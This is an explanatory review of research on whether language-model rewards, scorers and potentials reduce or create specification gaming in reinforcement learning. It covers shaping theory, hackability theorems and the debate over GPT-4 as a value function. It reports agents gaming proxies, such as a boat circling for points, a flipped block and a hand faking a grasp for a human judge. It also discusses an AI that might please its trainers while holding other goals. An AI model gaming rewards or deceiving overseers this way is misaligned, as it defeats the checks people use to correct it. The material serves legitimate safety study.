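# Whether Language-Model Priors Reduce or Create Specification Gaming in Reinforcement Learning

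## Rewards, proxies and the places where a language model enters

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training changes the program so that it collects more reward over time. The reward is a proxy for the task a person has in mind, and an agent may score very well but leave the task undone. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to reduce this problem with language models, which can write the reward, judge how the agent is doing or block some of its actions. These models are trained on huge amounts of human text, and researchers hope this lets them interpret goals such as "open the drawer" or "win the race" roughly as people do. Researchers still disagree about whether language models reduce the flaws an agent can exploit or add new ones.

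A toy problem from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) introduces the basic terms. A bicycle is on a track with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move along the row, in either direction, gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. The bicycle's position is the state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "always go right". The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, and in most problems later rewards count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. From the leftmost position, "always go right" earns −1, −1, −1 and then 100. The return is 97 with γ = 1, which means no discounting, and about 70 with γ = 0.9. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, and in this problem it is "always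 go right".

The same terms apply to training language models themselves. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, an action as the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy as the language model. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single score, for example for a correct answer.

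### When the score and the task come apart

The intended task is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the number the agent trains on. The best-known gap between the two comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that an agent learned to play in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the company's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

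This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that fails the intended task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of around 60 examples. When the exploited objective is a training reward, as with the boat, researchers also call it reward hacking. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The CoastRunners score was a fair measure of racing as long as the players wanted to race.

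The damage a flawed reward does depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely training searches for behaviour that scores well. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm may miss the loophole and end up closer to what the designer wanted. A very good one may find an intricate solution that nobody foresaw.

Rewarding only the finished task is still difficult, because someone has to define "finished". In a Lego-stacking experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller definition would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to omit one of these conditions.

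### Why designers add rewards, and what the additions cost

Many tasks have a natural test at the end, such as whether a drawer is open. If the environment's own test, the task check, is the only source of reward, the reward is sparse. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, explain that agents struggle with sparse rewards because every failed attempt earns the same zero. The agent gets no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance, and even then it has to work out which of its many actions led to the success. In their robot-arm experiments, some runs with a sparse reward reached the goal early and soon learned the best policy, but many others never reached it and scored zero throughout training.

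Designers therefore add rewards for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The simplest kind is an additive bonus, which is extra reward with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose the designer of the bicycle track adds 3 points for every move to the right along the row. A right move now earns 2 points and a left move still loses 1, so rolling forward and back gains one point each time. Without discounting, another round trip before finishing always increases the total reward, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Whether discounting fixes this depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, rolling back and forth forever is worth about 51 points from the leftmost position, compared with about 103 for going straight to the goal. At γ = 0.999, it is worth about 501, compared with 106.

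The same thing has happened in real experiments. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Any bonus for something that usually happens on the way to a goal gives an agent one more thing to exploit. The targets in CoastRunners were such a bonus, and an agent could collect the reward for hitting them without going to the finish.

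Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids the trap. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns each state a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the extra reward is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. The agent gains reward by moving to a more promising state and loses reward by moving back. This leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged under conditions that Ng and colleagues and later authors worked out. On the bicycle track, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A right move still earns 2 points, but a left move now loses 4, so rolling forward and back loses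 2 points, the same as without any bonus. Every route from the leftmost position to the goal earns the same 9 extra points, with or without detours.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the underlying reward, even when that reward is faulty. If the designer of the Lego task had added a perfect potential to the faulty height reward, flipping the block would still have been a good policy.

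### Four places for a language model

A language-model prior is knowledge that a model gained from human text and that a designer uses to shape an agent's reward, exploration or choice of actions. Designers use it in four main ways, which differ in what the agent can influence.

The model can write reward code from a description of the task and the environment's variables. The code might, for example, compute the reward from the distance between a gripper and a handle. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes the code before training and it stays fixed throughout. The agent can then affect the reward only through the variables that the code reads, but these may be enough for it to game the reward, as the Lego agent did with a single variable. The method also requires variables that describe the situation usefully, a limit that Müller and Kudenko take from an earlier comparison of reward-generating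 methods.

Second, a language model can act as a scorer, whose judgement of states, events or whole episodes becomes the reward. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the user wrote a prompt once, before training, that described the desired behaviour or gave a few examples of it. During training, a parser turned the outcome of each episode into text, a version of GPT-3 answered whether the outcome met the user's objective, and a second parser turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The prompt, the parsers and the model stayed the same throughout, so the agent could affect the reward only through its behaviour. But an agent can change what a judge sees without doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues recall a case with a human judge, in which a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the hand seemed to be grasping the object.

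The model can also supply the potential function. Müller and Kudenko give a small vision-language model pairs of images from the agent's own attempts and ask which is closer to the goal. They fit a neural network to the answers, scale its output to lie between 0 and 0.9 (reaching the goal earns a reward of 1), and use the result as Φ. The goal description, prompt template and shaping formula stay fixed during training, but the potential changes because the system keeps refitting the network to images from the agent's exploration. The agent therefore has some influence over the potential, and the shaping formula has to prevent the agent from benefiting from that influence.

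In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) leave less open to change. They write a list of milestones for each task once, from the task description and one successful expert run, and a frozen model places the agent's current situation on that list. The agent can influence this placement only through the history of actions and observations that the model reads. However, their training method discounts the shaped rewards more steeply than the formula assumes, so the potentials of intermediate states no longer cancel out of the return. Zhao and colleagues note that the result is not classical policy-preserving shaping. The guarantee therefore does not apply to every method described as using a potential.

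Lastly, the model can constrain the agent's actions without changing the reward, either by vetoing actions as they come up or by writing rules beforehand. The designer settles the rules or the prompt before training, but the agent influences which situations the constraints apply to and how those situations look. Because the same results still earn the same reward, training will push the agent towards whatever high-scoring behaviour the constraints permit. If a rule banned circling in the CoastRunners lagoon, for example, the agent could still earn points for hitting targets everywhere else on the course.

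### Two questions to keep apart

A language model's judgement may match the intended task on ordinary behaviour but no longer match it when an agent is searching for high scores.

OpenAI's researchers had raised both worries in 2016. They suggested that a system might learn a "common sense" reward from many similar games, for instance that the point of a race is to finish it. But they warned that such a reward could carry over badly to a new setting. An agent used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a small matter where it is a serious one. They also warned that a neural network inferring the reward might assign high reward to strange situations that correspond to no reasonable goal. A test on everyday examples has a decent chance of catching the first kind of error but could easily miss the second, which an agent under strong optimisation pressure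 is good at finding.

Some of the accuracy figures on the first question are high. Zhao and colleagues gave seven off-the-shelf models pairs of partly completed attempts at household chores and school-science tasks in two simulated environments. The models picked the attempt that was further along 92.5% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was lower, at 74.7%, when the models had to place a single attempt on the list of milestones, where guessing would score 20% or less.

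Müller and Kudenko's experiments suggest that this sort of accuracy is only loosely tied to what happens in training. They tested a labelling model on pictures from expert runs, then used its judgements in training either as a potential or directly as a reward added to the task check. The labeller was right 59% of the time on a button-pressing task and 55% on a window-opening task, where always naming the same picture would score 49.5%. Used directly, its judgements interfered with learning to press the button, the task with the better labels, but helped with the window. Used as a potential, they helped with both. With only five runs per setting, this may be partly noise, but it is what one would expect if where a judge errs matters as well as how often. The labeller also chose whichever picture came second at least 80% of the time, but the agent could not exploit this bias because the system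 drew the pairs at random.

Kwon and colleagues separately measured how often the model's rewards agreed with a known correct reward and how often the trained agent then behaved correctly. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, the two figures moved together. This is encouraging, but the test left the agent almost no room to find loopholes. The agent made a single choice, to accept or refuse, and its rewards came from answers that Kwon and colleagues had saved in advance for 50 proposals.

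Accuracy on a fixed set of examples bears on the first of these two questions, and the shaping theorem bears on the second. The theorem holds for good and bad potentials alike, so it cannot show whether a model understands a task. Training experiments can address both questions if a check independent of the language model tests the finished agent and training is intensive enough to expose loopholes. Zhao and colleagues met the first condition. By the environment's own check, agents trained with the model's progress judgements added completed about 5 percentage points more tasks than agents trained on outcomes alone. Case reports, such as one from the dungeon game NetHack, show that a failure can happen but not how often. Evidence is harder to interpret when the agent is itself a language model, because it may interpret the designer's intent correctly and still score by other means.

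## The argument that text-trained models know what a task means

The case for drawing rewards from language models rests on three premises: hand-written rewards go wrong because designers leave out things that people take for granted, human text records many of those things, and a model trained on that text can apply them to situations its designers never described. If all three hold, a reward drawn from the model should omit less than a hand-written one, leaving an agent less to exploit. The paper *AI Finds A Way* argues instead that language-model priors can create specification gaming.

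### What hand-written rewards leave out

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the first premise with a thought experiment. Someone in a wheelchair, whose mother is inside a burning building, has a device that makes specified outcomes happen. The device does not accept English, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and tells it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

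The user did not think to exclude these outcomes because no human rescuer would consider them. The user also cares about the mother's health and state of mind, and a little about the family dog, but none of this is in the wish. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains all of the wisher's morality. This conclusion is much stronger than the case for language models needs. It is also awkward for that case, because the mother still died after the ban on explosions made the wish more complete.

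Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, gives a similar example from finance. A client asks an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it chooses an extremely risky strategy, because expected wealth ignores the chance of ending up without enough for necessities. The designers change the objective to the probability of reaching a comfortable minimum. The client then retires rich on paper, but she cannot sell her holdings without destroying their price. Nay argues that every reward is a proxy, because nobody can put a value on every action in every possible state of the world. Even narrow rules leave gaps. In an experiment Nay cites, 52 programmers independently wrote code to enforce simple speed limits, and their programs differed significantly in the number and type of tickets they issued on the same driving data.

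Some goals are extremely hard to define. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) wanted agents that keep learning new and interesting skills. Earlier researchers had rewarded measurable stand-ins such as novelty, but an agent can score well on novelty by producing many results that differ only superficially. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law and doubt that any hand-made formula for interestingness will do better.

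The premise fits the boat in CoastRunners and the flipped Lego block well, but it fits some other cases badly. The rider of the circling bicycle was obviously supposed to reach the destination. The designers got the arithmetic of the bonus wrong, and knowing what people want from a bicycle does not by itself correct that error. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera is a harder case for the premise, because the judge was a person who already had the common sense that a language model is supposed to supply.

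### What text records and how well models apply it

Zhang and colleagues argue that text should contain the missing knowledge because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring. Kwon and colleagues make the same argument about human behaviour in general to explain why a prompt can replace a formula. They give the example of an agent that negotiates salaries. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want it to be stubborn, while a new hire who cares about good relations may want it to be versatile. Few people could write a formula for "versatile", though most could point to an example of it.

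Nay would rely on court opinions. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive more than 60 miles per hour", from standards, such as "drive reasonably". The rule gives the wrong answer when a passenger is dying and the hospital is far away. The standard can cover that case, but a driver learns little from it without knowing how people apply it. Courts have recorded how they apply standards in a very large number of situations. Nay is most interested in the standard of fiduciary duty, the obligation of people such as trustees, lawyers and investment advisers to act in someone else's interest. The retirement client would keep her stated objective and add that the adviser must serve as her fiduciary.

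According to Nay, AI reverses the usual trade-off between rules and standards. For people, rules are hard to write but easy to follow, whereas standards are hard to follow because nobody knows in advance how a court will rule. A machine would need extensive training to learn a standard but could then easily apply it to cases that nobody had listed. This would shift judgment to the machine. A human adviser's reading of the standard is subject to a court's review, while the machine would apply its own reading, learned from past cases, as it acts. Nay keeps courts as the final authority and counts this as an advantage, because judges already settle disputes about work they could not do themselves. But a court rules afterwards, so it does not correct each reward during training.

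Nay tested whether models had learned the standard. The starting point was more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the duty most. GPT-3.5 then broke each opinion into steps, with the circumstances, the action someone took and the court's view of that action, and further filtering left just over 500 opinions. Given only the circumstances and the action, a small OpenAI model from 2020 predicted the court's view 27% of the time, a later version of GPT-3 73% and GPT-3.5 78%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. (The models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct, and this may be how the oldest one did worse than chance.)

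I would not read much into the 78%.

The model that scored highest also wrote the test items, and Nay's paralegals had not yet checked them. The wording of an item can also reveal the answer. In Nay's published example, one action is described as a bank having "failed to monitor" a pension plan's investments, and someone with little legal knowledge could guess that the court viewed this unfavorably.

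Kwon and colleagues' negotiation experiment is better evidence, because GPT-3's judgments could be checked against exact definitions. An agent bargained with a partner over books, hats and balls. GPT-3 saw three sample negotiations with short explanations, then judged whether the agent had negotiated in a given style, such as "stubborn", which the researchers defined as repeating the same proposal. Its labels were right 90% of the time on average. A conventional classifier trained on the same three samples was right 50% of the time and needed hundreds more samples to match GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels showed the right style 80% of the time, compared with 33% for the classifier's labels and 84% for the true reward. In a pilot study, ten people chose their own styles, such as "polite" or "ambitious". On average, they rated agents trained for their chosen style 3.72 out of 5 and agents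 trained for the opposite style 1.56.

Some of this apparent understanding may be recall. In another experiment, researchers asked GPT-3 which outcomes of well-known two-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, met an objective such as equality. When they shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, accuracy fell for most objectives. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen the games with their usual payoffs in training.

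### Why good judgement does not yet mean less gaming

The conclusion that agents will find less to exploit needs a different kind of evidence, and the main experiment in OMNI shows why. Zhang and colleagues used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 dull ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, from two to ten, and 1,023 extremely hard ones, which they assumed the agent would always fail.

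They then compared three ways of choosing what the agent should practise. The first picked tasks at random. The second favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, a sign that it was learning. The third, OMNI, built on the second but also used GPT-3 to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do. It cut the chance of picking a boring task by a factor of a thousand.

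| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. GPT-3's choices worked almost as well as an ideal filter built for comparison. This is good evidence that the model could tell a new skill from a minor variation.

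GPT-3 chose the tasks, but the environment determined whether the agent had completed them and supplied the reward. The agent earned nothing for making a task look interesting, so training never pushed it to find GPT-3's mistakes. If GPT-3 misjudged a task, the agent wasted some practice. The result is therefore not evidence that GPT-3's judgement resists gaming.

Zhang and colleagues went further by having GPT-4 both invent tasks in a simulated kitchen and write the code that decided whether the agent had completed them. The agent trained on these tests and learned 13 tasks, while the comparison methods learned 2 and 0. But the same kind of test also produced the final count, so exploiting a loophole would have counted as a success. One sample task is to slice a potato with a knife. GPT-4's code checks that the potato is visible, then that the knife is visible, then that the potato is sliced,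 but not that the knife did the slicing. The language model was supposed to prevent this kind of omission, though whether an agent could exploit it depends on the simulator.

Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own method. They write that any model of interestingness will show flaws once something optimises against it, and they suggest updating the model with human feedback as often as necessary. Nay likewise concedes that more capable AI predicts human intentions better but also optimises a flawed objective harder.

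### The dispute over GPT-4 as a value function

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, had long treated it as a hard problem to distinguish valuable outcomes from others for an advanced agent. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post addressed to MIRI's Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look easier than MIRI had suggested. The post set off a long argument about how much language models had changed the problem.

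Barnett distinguished a system that understands human values from a function that people can actually use. A system that only understands them might lie or not answer when asked about an outcome. GPT-4 does answer, and Barnett put its judgements close to those of an average person. Barnett concluded that designers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". By this Barnett meant a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would, whereas a value function in reinforcement learning predicts future reward. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values.

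Yudkowsky replied under the post that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that MIRI's argument had always been about preferences. He argued that because human wishes are complicated, there is a lot to get into the preferences, which makes a difficult step more dangerous. In May 2024 he added a note to the essay on wishes, explaining that it concerned the complexity of what a superintelligence would need to want, not what it could fail to predict.

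Barnett answered that the post had explicitly not accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people. Its claim was that a short program can refer to a complicated function. If a model already supplies the function, an AI only has to care about that function's output, and nobody has to write out human values in full. Bensinger objected that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks what is good would also be short, yet nobody thinks it would help much. Other commenters thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the telephone is slow, lacks context and is less capable than the AI asking the question. The comparison is fairly apt for present-day reward design, because GPT-3 in Kwon and colleagues' experiments also judged from a short text summary that someone else's program had written.

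Soares's objection bears most directly on specification gaming. Soares thinks the hard part is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them, rather than knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. A system could answer moral dilemmas as well as a person does without solving that problem. Soares recalled Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers whether its objective is what people value or what they approve of. The AI could settle the question by building something that only looks good to people and seeing whether they approve.

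Barnett replied that GPT-4 understands moral points far subtler than the flat tyre example, and that it can do nearly as well as ordinary people here. Soares did not dispute the comparison but denied that people can do this either, at least directly and in a form that would suit a superintelligent optimiser. He thought careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the AI at whatever humans would find worth pursuing. He warned against pointing it at a language model's imitation of a human instead, because small errors in the imitation could cause large differences in the result.

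A year later, Barnett held the same position but regretted the post's careless wording and restated the argument more clearly. In the restatement, older thought experiments imagined an AI that follows a flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This is a claim about how a model behaves when someone gives it an instruction, but the 2023 proposal was to use a model's judgements as a target for an optimiser. A model that follows instructions sensibly could still be an unreliable target, because it might overrate some strange outcome that a trained agent would find.

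### Four separate claims

Much of the argument is clearer if one separates four claims: that the model understands the task, that it reports its judgement faithfully, that the judgement stays reliable under optimisation pressure, and that the trained agent adopts the goal.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that capable models can understand what people want. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to struggle to predict what people would approve of. He and another commenter disagreed more narrowly about what the training text covers. Yudkowsky would want a superintelligence to value things like low impact on the world, and argued that the text lacks such concepts because people do not have those values. The other commenter replied that people do write about them. This disagreement matters less for tasks like opening a drawer than for governing a superintelligence.

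Barnett argues that models faithfully report what they understand, as well as understanding it. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky objected much to the claim about reporting for ordinary questions. Faithful reporting can still fail without deceit. In Kwon and colleagues' two-player games, GPT-3 correctly defined three of the four objectives and partly defined the other, but was less consistent at working out which outcomes met them.

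The real disagreement about specification is over whether human-level judgement is enough under optimisation pressure. Soares denies that it is, and Zhang and colleagues expect their own model's judgement to fail once it becomes an optimisation target. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement. A fairly simple agent fooled a human judge by putting its hand in front of the camera, which counts against Barnett. In Barnett's favour, Kwon and colleagues trained negotiating agents directly on GPT-3's verdicts, and the agents mostly learned the intended styles. But those styles had simple definitions, and the experiment included no intensive search for ways to satisfy GPT-3 without them.

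Even a perfect reward would not guarantee that the agent adopts the goal, because it could learn some other goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Yudkowsky and Bensinger consider this the main difficulty, and Barnett's post does not resolve it. Bensinger argued that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but does not correct its preferences in the same way. A commenter objected that training can penalise bad preferences just as it penalises bad predictions. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal might please its trainers as a means to that goal, and training could not distinguish it from one that shared their aims. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thought that current models do care about people's preferences and that the open question is whether powerful ones will do so robustly. Tests of language-model agents provide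 more direct evidence on this than anything in the thread.

In the later essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith asks how closely an AI's motives have to match human ones. Carlsmith argues that image classifiers may be reliable enough for real use even though they make some mistakes that no person would, and that the same might be true of AIs with alien motives. Carlsmith is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares but shares their alarm at having to try it. The comparison is less reassuring about scorers, because training rewards an agent for reaching the situations that a scorer wrongly rates highly.

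## What theory says about better-informed rewards

A scorer that knows more about the task should overrate fewer situations. Formal results suggest this delays reward hacking but does not rule it out unless the designer also limits how far the agent can search or controls how the scorer's judgement enters the reward.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make behaviour worse. They compare the proxy with a true reward, an imagined reward that captures the intended task exactly. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and P(π) for its expected return under the proxy. For a given environment and set of policies, the proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

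P(π) < P(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent that raises its proxy return never lowers its true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. But a small change in the true values can make a proxy hackable. If the attic is truly worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally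 is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

These conclusions assume that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can randomise, the proxy that omits the kitchen fails too. For example, a policy that cleans only the bedroom, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns only 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward.

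Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less. Each policy can therefore be represented as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function as a direction. The return measures how far the point lies in that direction. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, and the agent can adjust its behaviour freely, some small adjustment increases the return under one reward and decreases it under the other.

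Over the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must be either trivial, so that every policy earns the same reward, or equivalent to the true reward, so that both rank all policies in the same order. The same is true over only the policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

The result changes if the list of policies is finite, such as the list of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For finite lists, Skalse and colleagues proved that some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. Along the way, it must reach a reward under which two policies tie. The first such reward no longer distinguishes between those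 two policies, but it has not yet reversed the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions, because the theorem fails if all the policies' frequencies lie on a single line. For example, with just two policies of unequal true value, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal.

The finite case offers limited practical help because the proof that an unhackable proxy of this kind exists starts from the true reward, which a designer does not have. The theorem also does not guarantee a simplification, meaning a proxy that treats some unequal policies as equal but otherwise keeps the true order. A simplification requires further conditions, and some rewards have no non-trivial simplification even when the agent can use only deterministic policies. In a world with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues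 found that a non-trivial simplification could treat only one pair of the four deterministic policies as equal.

To be unhackable, a reward from a language model would have to rank every randomised policy exactly as its designer would, and no one expects even a human judge to do that. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values, which is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion that no wish is safe unless it captures all of human morality.

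But the definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. It counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, which an agent is unlikely to find by chance. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change in the process. Hackability also doesn't mean that an agent will find the flaw, or that the flaw is serious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability leaves open whether the resulting policy does good or harm. A scorer that misorders two obscure policies by a tiny margin is hackable, and so is one that scores at random. The theorem therefore cannot establish whether a language model's reward is safer than a hand-written one.

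### Proxies that hold up on ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that allows for degrees. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal on the behaviour the designers have in mind. They represent this behaviour by a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

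CoastRunners fits this well if human players supply the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' own example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars behave like people, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the cars were trained to maximize average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely and the average rose, while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so their behaviour offered almost no evidence of this flaw in the proxy.

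*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The definition can also be too lenient, because an agent that exploits its reward but still does better than a poor base policy does not count as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation, r, to derive a bound on how much a new policy can lose:

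true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. To calculate it, one divides how often the new policy produces each combination of situation and action by how often the base policy does, averages this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracts 1.

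Suppose training raises the proxy return by one standard deviation. If r is 0.9, the bound guarantees that the true return has not fallen as long as χ² is below about 5.3. If r is 0.99, the limit is about 50, so the better-informed reward allows roughly ten times as much χ² divergence from the base policy. But the bound does not cover a policy that does anything the base policy never does, however high the correlation.

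This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in three simulators and on a chatbot. One simulator was the traffic task. In another, the agent set lockdown rules during a pandemic, with a proxy that left out political costs. In the third, it gave insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy that put the cost of insulin first. The table gives median true rewards over five runs; higher is better.

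| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | not tried |

The penalised agents beat the base policy on every task, though only slightly on the pandemic and chatbot tasks. These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer without access to the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

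What the penalty measures also matters. Chatbot developers usually penalise changes in the probabilities of the model's actions, which are its choices of words. In the insulin task, training with this kind of penalty failed to improve on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in the agent's actions, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

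The table has an empty cell because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the chatbot on the reward model that stood in for the true reward. That model was larger and more robust than the proxy, a small reward model trained on human preferences, but they had found that an agent could hack it too with enough optimisation pressure. This is perhaps the most relevant result for language-model scorers.

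*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work by training a policy against all proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This method guards against more kinds of error than a penalty around one proxy, but it still relies on an assumption about how good the proxies are.

### How much search a better judge can withstand

A simple calculation illustrates how long a flaw might stay hidden. If a judge wrongly gives top marks to 0.1% of the behaviours an agent might try, and each try is an independent draw from that pool, the chance that n tries include at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

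| Behaviours wrongly given top marks | 10 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes, it takes ten times as much search to find one, but a designer can easily cancel that improvement by training for longer. An accuracy test can miss mistakes because it is only a short search. A random sample of 500 behaviours would contain none of the worse judge's mistakes about 61% of the time, and the judge would seem perfect.

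A judge's mistakes do less harm if the agent has already found a real solution. Suppose the judge always recognises real successes but also gives top marks to one failure in 1,000, and the agent stops at the first behaviour that gets top marks. If 10% of its tries are real successes, the behaviour it stops at will be a real success 99% of the time. With the same judge, this falls to 50% if one try in 1,000 succeeds, and to 9% if one in 10,000 does. A language-model prior could therefore reduce reward hacking without making the judge more accurate, by guiding the agent to real successes more often.

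*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the same situation for language models that produce many answers and use an imperfect checker to pick one. With few answers, the system does almost as well as it would with a perfect checker, but its performance levels off as the number of answers grows.

Experiments with language models show a similar pattern. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied programming problems, where code can pass the tests and still contain a subtle bug. Answers accepted after many attempts were more likely to be wrong, because the models solved the easy problems early and only the hard ones remained. When wrong answers carried a penalty, further attempts soon brought diminishing and then negative returns, and in some cases the best number of attempts was zero.

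In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. They found more false positives on problems where the model had needed more attempts. Language models that rechecked the answers underestimated the checker's errors, which casts doubt on using one model to audit another.

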